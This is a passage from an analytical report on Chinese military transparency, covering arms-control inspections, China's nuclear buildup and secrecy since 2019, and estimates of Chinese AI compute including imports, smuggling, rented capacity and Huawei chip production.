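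In August 2017, China and a joint team from the other four countries inspected each other's border forces, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). The body that supervises both agreements still existed in April 2026, when China's foreign minister congratulated it on the 30th anniversary of the first agreement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026).

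This record is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the domestic-secrecy explanation. China gave foreign armies numbers that it kept from its own public. Neither side may publish the data or pass it to anyone else, even if the agreement ends. Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) noted that few details of the second agreement were public when the presidents signed it. So the secrecy habit may affect who receives the information more than whether China provides it.

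In return, China received the same information about Russian forces and a limit on their numbers, after decades of facing large Soviet armies. RFE/RL (1997) reported that at the signing, President Jiang Zemin called the 1997 agreement the first treaty in the Asia-Pacific region on reducing military forces. Equal treatment explains these terms best, but they were not a hard test of the weakness explanation, because relations with Russia were good and the limits covered only some forces. They applied to tanks, artillery, aircraft and short-range missiles, but not to long-range nuclear missiles or forces on the coast facing Taiwan.

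### Why the United States got less

During the same years, the US military asked China for openness outside any treaty. According to Gallagher, US officers gave detailed briefings and offered visits to sensitive sites, hoping China would do the same. China published its first official papers on security, arms control and defense, and let senior American officers into installations that no American had seen before. The Americans considered this meager. Chinese officials replied that revealing equally sensitive information would be dangerous and embarrassing for a much weaker country.

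China declined much of this offer of equal disclosure, so equal treatment alone cannot explain its choices. China's relative weakness better fits the contrast between its dealings with the United States and with its border partners, because the border partners were friendlier than the United States and Russia was no longer clearly stronger along the border.

The legal form of the request may have mattered too. Gallagher finds a consensus among Chinese experts that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties. But she adds that what China accepts as part of a binding treaty may be unacceptable as a separate transparency measure. Unlike an informal request for a tour, a treaty gives China something in return and limits how the other side may use inspections.

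The United States has also restricted access. After the Cox Report, Congress listed facilities and operations that Chinese military personnel must not see, including all nuclear operations and Defense Department laboratories. The United States was the stronger side, but it too saw a risk in openness because it feared losing its technological lead.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons for every member. In the negotiations, China at first leaned toward weak inspections. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in 1984, then backed away after the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted them. When the United States proposed a slower and weaker procedure in 1991, China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave it guarded approval. Other governments won a stronger one, and China signed the convention in January 1993, on the day it opened for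 signature.

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must declare any chemical weapons, any former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. The organisation's inspectors then visit to check the declarations. China declared former production facilities, which revealed that it had once had a chemical weapons program, and it has regularly let inspectors into its commercial plants. Its participation does not prove that its declarations are complete, and the United States has questioned whether China declared all of its past activities.

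The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another and inspectors go in at short notice. Under a "red-light" rule, the inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. This makes challenge inspections much harder to block than any inspection China would accept in the test-ban treaty three years later.

China's weakness can explain why it accepted chemical weapons inspections that go ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop them, but demanded that nuclear test inspections go ahead only if the council votes to approve them. China did not depend on chemical weapons for its survival, whereas an inspector near a nuclear test site might learn something about the nuclear force that protected it. Equal treatment does not explain the difference, because both treaties apply the same inspection rules to every member.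 Another possible explanation is the US accusation against the *Yinhe*, which came a few months after China signed the chemical treaty and may have hardened Chinese views of how Washington would use a right to accuse.

China gained fairly concrete benefits from joining the convention. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which mattered to China's growing chemical industry. It also obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

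### Civilian nuclear sites

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984. The agency uses reports and inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. It does not require this of the five recognized nuclear powers, including China, but each has volunteered some civilian sites.

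China's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in 1989. China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency decides which of them to inspect. The list excludes military sites. A further agreement, in force since 2002, requires China to report on its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules are unequal and favor China. For more than two decades, China refused to join on the grounds that the treaty discriminated against developing countries, even though China itself would have been on the privileged side. It accepted that privilege when it joined in 1992. The weakness explanation accounts for this better than the equal-treatment explanation, because an attacker would learn very little about where the missiles are from a list of power plants and civilian fuel facilities.

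Trade also gave China a reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1985, but Washington would not carry it out in full unless China joined the treaty. China's nuclear industry was eager for the country to join. Gallagher argues that the economic benefits were not enough to persuade China until the superpowers had started to cut their own arsenals.

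### The arms register and Taiwan

Since 1993 the United Nations has published a register in which governments report how many tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other major weapons they imported and exported in the previous year. The reports are voluntary and public, and nobody carries out inspections to check them. China reported from 1993 to 1997 but left out the optional figures on weapons its forces already held.

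China then stopped reporting to the UN register for almost a decade because the United States had listed US arms sales to Taiwan there. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objected to the island being listed like an ordinary foreign buyer. It resumed reporting in 2007, after the United States dropped the entries.

None of the three explanations predicts this interruption. China was no weaker in 1998, when it stopped reporting its arms deals, than in 1993, when it started. The rules had not changed, and a government that wanted secrecy for its own sake would not have resumed. The reports also gave away little, since the countries that sold China weapons could report the same deals. Beijing gained some credit for openness by reporting, and it could stop in protest without giving up any military advantage. An international chip declaration could easily run into the same problem,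 because so many of the chips come from Taiwan.

### The mistake of citing only refusals

China's refusals through 1995 were a poor guide to whether it would compromise on inspections under the test ban. Medeiros (2001) recalls that in 1994 the American and Chinese positions on the treaty, including those on national technical means, appeared irreconcilable. In 1996 China was still objecting that inspections might serve Western intelligence-gathering. The Independent reported at the time that the United States and Russia expected China to compromise, and it did.

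China's signature on a treaty does not always mean that inspectors get full access. No inspector has visited China under the test-ban treaty, and China chose which civilian nuclear sites to offer for inspection. It has also stayed out of US-Russian agreements limiting nuclear missiles. The cases below are therefore better evidence of the terms China will accept than of its general attitude to openness.

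| Case | What China disclosed, and to whom | What China gained | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, signed 1996 | Promised members monitoring data and inspections; no inspections so far | A higher voting threshold; India and Pakistan must ratify | Equal treatment on evidence; weakness on approving inspections |
| Border agreements, 1996 and 1997 | Troop and weapon numbers, with inspections, for four neighbors only | The same data in return; limits on Russian forces | Equal treatment |
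| US military exchanges, 1990s | Policy papers and some site visits, much less than Washington asked | Contact with the US military | Weakness |
| Chemical weapons, signed 1993 | Former weapons factories and industrial plants, to an international body | Chemical trade; Japan must clear abandoned weapons | Equal treatment, with little military risk |
| Civilian nuclear safeguards, from 1989 | Selected civilian sites, to an international agency | Nuclear trade and standing | Weakness |
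| UN arms register, from 1993 | Arms imports and exports, to the public; no reports from 1998 to 2006 | Credit for openness; a way to protest over Taiwan | None of the three |

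## Whether secrecy eased as China's arsenal grew

China made most of those decisions when its nuclear force was small. The force has more than doubled since 2019, so the argument can now be tested. Kardon's reasoning in 2010 implies that if weakness justifies secrecy, growing strength should bring more openness. It brought very little from 2017 to December 2026. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium, barely acknowledged its arsenal's largest expansion ever, and dropped arms-control talks with the United States after one round. It did announce a major missile test in advance, and in 2026 it held quiet talks with Washington again.

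### How much stronger China became

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) now estimates about 620. The American stockpile hardly changed. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* gives 3,708 warheads for 2022. For January 2026, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimated that the United States and Russia, which has the larger stockpile, each had around 3,700 to 4,400 warheads, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*.

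| Year | Chinese warheads | US stockpiled warheads | US warheads per Chinese warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | about 290 | about 4,000 | 14 |
| 2022 | over 400 | 3,708 | 9 |
| 2026 | about 620 | about 3,700 | 6 |
| 2030 (projected) | over 1,000 | about 3,700, if unchanged | under 4 |

The Chinese figures for 2022 and 2030 come from the Pentagon. The gap in weapons ready to fire is much wider than the table shows. The United States has over 1,700 deployed warheads, while China is thought to store nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles.

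China has caught up much faster in launchers. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, which would make China's total roughly equal to that of the United States. China's 350 newest silos alone equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental force. Kristensen and colleagues think over 300 of the 475 launchers may have missiles assigned. The Pentagon counts 550 launchers but only 400 missiles for them. It also counts 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, up from 18 in 2018.

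All of these numbers are outsiders' estimates, because China has never published the size of its arsenal. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s. The Pentagon's estimate then roughly doubled in two years, and some of that jump may reflect better intelligence rather than new weapons. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The arsenal has almost certainly grown a lot, but its exact size is uncertain.

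### The plutonium reports stop

China used to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency each year how much plutonium it had separated from civilian reactor fuel. Kristensen and colleagues, citing the Pentagon, note that it has not reported this stockpile since 2017.

The reports mattered because plutonium limits how many warheads a country can build. Wu's argument against the highest estimates of China's arsenal depended on that limit. China reportedly stopped making weapons plutonium in the mid-1980s, and a panel of independent experts estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes available. Together with its highly enriched uranium, that might be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

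New civilian plants could raise that ceiling. China is building two large fast-breeder reactors in Fujian province, and plants in Gansu province to extract plutonium from used fuel. By some estimates, the two reactors could yield more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. If 2.9 tonnes is enough for 1,000 warheads, that would be enough for over 100 more each year. China insists that the reactors are for civilian use only, a claim that yearly reports would have helped it support. Some experts consider breeders a very inefficient way to make weapon-grade material.

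The vulnerability argument does not explain this silence well. An attacker cannot use a national total for civilian plutonium to locate any missile, or even to work out how many there are today. But a rival can use it to estimate how large the arsenal could become, and a government planning a build-up might want to hide that so the rival does not respond early. Zhang finds that China set the scale of its new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, shortly before the reports ended. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

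### The silos that satellites found

In 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. The silos are about three kilometers apart, and the fields together cover almost 3,000 square kilometers. Foreign researchers found the fields in commercial satellite images and published their findings in 2021.

Zhao recounts that the Chinese government at first said nothing, while state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its nuclear forces and said it had modernized its arsenal only for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao finds it hard to see how a larger arsenal is safer. He adds that if American weapons had caused the build-up, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

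Li Bin predicted that a stronger China could publish its numbers and keep only its locations secret. The reverse has happened in the silo fields, where commercially available images show where each silo is, but outsiders do not know how many contain missiles. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100. SIPRI said China had loaded hundreds by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, although they accept that it could have happened unobserved.

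China has a good military reason to keep secret which silos hold missiles. An attacker who fires two warheads at each of the 320 silos needs 640, more than a third of deployed American warheads. If only 100 silos held missiles and the attacker knew which ones, it would need 200. Secrecy would therefore force the attacker to use 440 more warheads.

China had no comparable reason to stay silent about whether the silos existed, because satellites had already revealed them. Embarrassment may explain some of its secrecy. In April and May 2024, covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide or protect repairs. A few months earlier, US intelligence had reported that corruption had left some silos with faulty lids. Faulty lids would be a military weakness worth hiding, but they would also embarrass the people in charge.

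### One round of talks and some advance notice

In November 2023 American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control. China chose not to follow up, citing displeasure at American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China had also stopped reporting to the UN arms register in 1998 over Taiwan. Weakness is a poor explanation for China's decision not to follow up on the 2023 talks, because they did not require it to reveal anything about its missiles.

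China was more open about missile tests. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan Island into the Pacific, its first such launch since 1980. It told the United States, France and some other countries beforehand, but not Japan or the Philippines. China and Russia also have a standing agreement to notify each other of launches.

These notices reduce the risk that another government will mistake a test for an attack. They reveal little, since the United States would detect a long-range launch anyway. A successful test can also help China deter an attack, as Wu had argued. On July 6, 2026, for example, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it was a JL-2 and that China had never before tested one to its maximum range.

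China also displays new weapons at parades, as it did in 2010, when Kardon complained about this kind of openness. At the September 2025 parade, one vehicle carried a canister marked "DF-31BJ". Analysts think the J stands for *jing* ("well"), which the Chinese military uses to mean a silo. If they are right, China has revealed which missile it designed for the new silo fields, but not how many it has built.

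### The 2025 white paper on transparency

In November 2025 the Chinese government set out its current position in China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the document the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years. The passage on transparency is short, and it attaches several conditions:

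- Transparency should be "conducive to strategic mutual trust". A disclosure that China thinks would damage trust does not qualify.
- It should take account of each country's "security environment and interests". Countries in different positions can therefore owe different amounts of openness.
- Countries should implement it "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions", so no outside body can set the standard.
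- In the current international situation, "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance".

The government then calls its peaceful development, its strategy of self-defense and its no-first-use pledge "the most practical measure of transparency". As further evidence of openness, it lists 12 white papers since 1995 and six national reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It says these documents explain how China's nuclear capabilities have developed, but it gives no number of warheads, missiles or silos.

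The conditions are very close to those in China's report to the 2010 treaty conference, although its arsenal has more than doubled since then. But the stated reason for withholding numbers seems to have shifted. In 2020 Fu Cong said that an extremely limited force needed some ambiguity. The white paper puts policy ahead of numbers because of "the current international security situation". Unlike the earlier reason, this one need not weaken as the arsenal grows, because Beijing can use it for as long as it considers the situation bad.

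China's promise to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" is equally flexible. China has never said how large that minimum is, so growing from 290 warheads to 620 did not contradict the promise.

In the white paper, the government does disclose some information about capabilities, saying that it is improving early warning, command and control, rapid response, and its missiles' ability to survive an attack and get through defenses. The Arms Control Association points out that this does not confirm the American claim that China is preparing for launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them.

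The government is more open about inspections by international bodies. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it says is more than any other member. The test-ban organization has certified six monitoring stations in China since December 2016, most recently one in Kunming in August 2025. So China's reluctance is concentrated on its nuclear forces and the material that could expand them, and its secrecy did not increase in every area as it grew stronger.

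### An accusation about a test in 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of preparing for larger ones. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

The organization that runs the test-ban monitoring system confirmed that its sensors detected two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site on that date. It could not say what caused them because they were far smaller than the 500-ton explosion the system is meant to detect. American officials allege an explosion of about 10 tons. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors earthquakes, said the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. Satellite images show new buildings and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, but Kristensen and colleagues caution that construction does not prove China plans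 to test.

As with the *Yinhe*, Washington has made a serious accusation and published little to support it. China could answer by opening the site, but nobody can require it to while the test-ban treaty is not in force. A government that had cheated would refuse, but one with nothing to hide might also refuse because it objects to the precedent, so China's secrecy is very weak evidence of what happened in 2020.

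Later developments made a shared investigation harder. On May 1, France, Britain and the United States proposed talks on better ways to monitor tests, including very small ones. On October 8, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated the accusation at a public event in New York, and several diplomatic observers found his presentation "confrontational", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

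### Did China propose laboratory visits?

On October 6, CNN reported that the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, described the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. But the idea came from China, according to the only source CNN cited on this point, who is also mentioned in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The visits would have covered US Department of Energy laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was also willing to discuss test sites. China still firmly refused any talks that might limit its build-up, as the Russian agency Sputnik noted in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026).

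Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had made no such proposal. Both the report and the denial rely on unnamed sources. Both may be true, since an official can raise an idea informally without his government proposing it. The talks were at an early stage.

If the report is accurate, China was willing to be more open than its public statements suggest. But this would not show that greater strength had made it more open, because it had allowed similar visits before 1999, when its arsenal was much smaller. In March 2026 China took diplomats from almost 20 countries to the "816" nuclear plant in Chongqing, according to Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), but that visit involved less risk because the plant is no longer in use.

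### What Xi left out on November 19

For years China has said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it joins disarmament talks. On October 16 two officials restated parts of that position. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that the country with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions". Eastmoney's *特朗普称美国正与俄罗斯、中国就无核化进行对话 外交部回应* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in Beijing that asking China to join talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and not feasible, because its force was not remotely of the same order of magnitude as the American and Russian ones. Taken literally, the Chinese idiom she used is out of date, since the American stockpile is no longer ten times the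 size of China's.

On November 19 Xi hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They did not mention limits, numbers or inspections.

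Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. He may have been showing flexibility, or he may have been being polite to his guests at a summit about peace. Officials had restated the demand only a month earlier, and China has not withdrawn it.

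Trump's account of China's terms may be more informative. That morning he told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 stockpiled warheads, almost three times China's current total. In 2020 Fu had demanded that the United States cut to roughly China's level. If Trump reported the exchange accurately, China has considerably reduced its demand, but he is the only source for the 2,000 figure.

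Formal negotiations do not seem close. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but gave no reason to expect formal talks soon, Sputnik's *俄副外長：核軍控對話近期不會重啓* (2026) reported.

### Outmatched, or driven by politics?

China may have stayed secretive because it still feels outmatched. Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary, and the old force could barely reach it. Zhang thinks China is building up mainly because it fears that American weapons could destroy most of its missiles on the ground and that missile defenses could stop the rest. If so, facing a much stronger enemy, China may feel no safer with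 620 warheads than it did with 290, and it has as much reason as ever to hide them.

Zhao disagrees with the military part of this explanation. He points out that American capabilities improved gradually, and that China did not expand quickly after the United States announced a missile-defense program in 1983 or left the treaty limiting such defenses in 2002. This objection does not refute Zhang's account, because both events took place before China saw the United States as its main adversary. Zhao's other two points are harder to answer. Silos are not the cheapest way to beat missile defenses, although he accepts that they help against a surprise attack. Shortly before the discovery, senior Chinese experts, including military experts, were also saying that the existing force was largely adequate.

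Zhao instead thinks the main cause is political. Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status, and Zhao thinks he wants a larger force partly to make the United States accept China's rise. Xi has also concentrated power, which has pushed experts aside and made nuclear policymaking more secretive. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao wrote in a 2026 essay that many top Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. This would explain the windmills story, because officials who did not know the plan could hardly have explained it.

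Political motives explain why China built up its arsenal better than they explain why it has not disclosed the arsenal's size. A force meant to impress Washington has to be visible, and a government that wanted credit for its strength could publish a number. Perhaps parades and foreign satellites are enough to show the United States that China is growing stronger, without raising the questions that an official figure would bring. But the political explanation is then hard to disprove, because it can account for both display and concealment.

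The two explanations overlap, because deciding which country is the main adversary is itself a political judgment. If Zhang is right, China might become less secretive once its force was safe, but if Zhao is right, a safe force would not be enough.

### Could a safer force already be permitting openness?

More hopefully, China's larger force may have begun to make its leaders less anxious. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger force could make them less concerned about its survivability and therefore less likely to overreact. They also think China may become more transparent over the next decade if it participates more in arms-control talks, though they expect this to take time. The 2024 launch notice, the contacts in 2026 and Xi's omission would all be consistent with China's leaders becoming less anxious.

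The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that secrecy eased because the arsenal grew. China's arsenal grew fastest in the early 2020s, when the government was denying the expansion and had stopped reporting its plutonium. The Pentagon estimates that growth then slowed and the total stayed in the low 600s of warheads. The new contacts came during this slower period, in a year when Trump and Xi met in September and again in November, so better relations are a simpler explanation than a few additional warheads.

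China's nuclear openness has tracked its relations with the United States more closely than it has tracked the size of its arsenal. The laboratory visits stopped after the Cox Report. China left the arms-control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan and resumed contacts when the two presidents were meeting regularly. This supports the part of China's argument about a hostile rival more than the part about weakness.

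The test is not over, however. China has not finished filling its silos, and a country may be most secretive while it is still building, when a rival that knew the plan could respond before the new weapons were ready. Several future developments would help show which explanation is right:

- **China stops growing.** If the arsenal levels off once the silos are full and early warning works, Zhang's explanation gains support. Growth that continues without any new American threat would favor Zhao's.
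- **The United States limits its missile defenses.** Zhang expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on these defenses and on American weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles. If Washington showed restraint and China neither slowed down nor disclosed more, military fear would be a weak explanation.
- **China publishes a total.** A warhead count, or even a ceiling, released after the silos were full would suggest that a safer force does permit openness. It would be more convincing if relations with Washington were poor at the time.
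- **Contacts survive a quarrel over Taiwan.** If another American arms sale ends the new dialogue, as happened after the 2023 talks, the relationship is still deciding how open China will be.
- **The plutonium reports resume.** If China has a secure force and still withholds them, it is probably hiding plans for further growth or keeping a secret out of habit.

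## Establishing which side is behind in compute

The size of the gap in compute depends on what one counts, as it does for warheads and launchers, and the data on compute are worse. China is behind in chips on every national count, by ratios ranging from about 4 to 1 to more than 100 to 1. But it has an advantage in electricity, and in early 2026 its best models came close to the best American ones.

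### The total stock

Epoch AI has two estimates of each country's share of AI compute. The newer one, from October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about 7 to 1.

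The other estimate divides computing power by who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on chip sellers' accounts, analysts' research and press reports, and it leaves out chips smuggled into China. The earlier figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China, about 6% of the world's 20.2 million, comes from it. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, about 13 times China's share.

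Epoch converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls, equals about 0.15 H100s, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

China's secrecy probably makes it look weaker in counts of computing power, because analysts record only what they can confirm. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) therefore treated their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. They also left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

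### Four sources of Chinese compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to add up every source of China's compute, including chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Its figures are for around the end of 2025.

| Source | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
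| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's stock. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute China's models need for training and daily use, gave almost the same number.

The first two rows are the most reliable, because they rest largely on company reports. Legal imports have grown little since. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. Beijing has sometimes limited imports itself. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. This matters for any plan to offer China chips in exchange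 for openness.

Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first takes the number of chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales it up, assuming that about a quarter of cases come to light. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each one sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute inside China would be smuggled.

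Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from China's own records. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) also used Chinese government records, along with trade and company data, to trace restricted chips to China through university purchases and other routes. China would not have published such records if it were strictly secretive about compute.

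Beijing seems to publish a national total. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. An H100 can perform about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers and about two with 8-bit numbers, so the official figure could be equivalent to 1.6 million H100s or 0.8 million. The higher number is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China. China has therefore released the kind of total for compute that it has never released for warheads, though outsiders cannot tell exactly what it covers.

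### The rule of November 19, 2026

Renting was the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and it was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. It can also be hard to say whose compute a rented chip is. ChinaTalk's biggest uncertainty is about a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. A compute declaration would have to specify whether chips are counted by owner, location or user.

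The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now restricted this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main requirements that took effect on November 19:

- **Data centers with Chinese customers.** Advanced chips need a US license if they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
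- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips also need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them. This second requirement exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters, but the exporter must report the transaction.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule is not a complete ban, so its effect will depend on how many licenses officials grant and what they consider significant. If all the rented capacity disappeared, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, or from 14% of the world's stock to 9%.

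The loss of future growth could matter more. In October the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that China's rented capacity would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Three weeks later Washington announced the rule. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that a source of compute becomes less safe once Americans can see its size.

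### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

As foreign sources become less reliable, China depends more on Huawei. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the computing power of China's domestic chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

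Even this comparison relies on specifications. Huawei's disclosures imply that its previous chip, the 910C, has 76% of the performance of an H100. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put it at 60%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on production. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but only 240,000 of them with high-bandwidth memory made in China. It expects another 750,000 to use slower memory and the rest to depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch assumes the stockpile will run out this year.

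China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but the Chinese chips that use the memory are falling further behind Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei. Epoch expects that ratio to shrink to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give a gap of about 100 to 1, so Epoch thinks Huawei's output could be only 1% of Nvidia's that year if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory. Adding smuggled memory equal to ten times China's entire domestic supply would raise that to only about 11%.

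Export controls also keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, probably cannot move beyond processes equivalent to 5 nanometers this decade. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, 384 in one system against 72 in Nvidia's, and plans to start stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips in 2030. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for its new chips, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still thought the company was unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

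American estimates of Huawei's output differ a lot. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. One B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the top of that range is 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's estimate of 880,000. The Institute for Progress expected American production of 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

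### Yearly additions and the largest site

The gap in new chips is much wider than the gap in total stock. Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is more than all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and about 26 times Huawei's output. Google's chips add to the American lead. Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China's share of the world's stock is therefore probably falling, and estimates from the end of 2025 may already overstate it.

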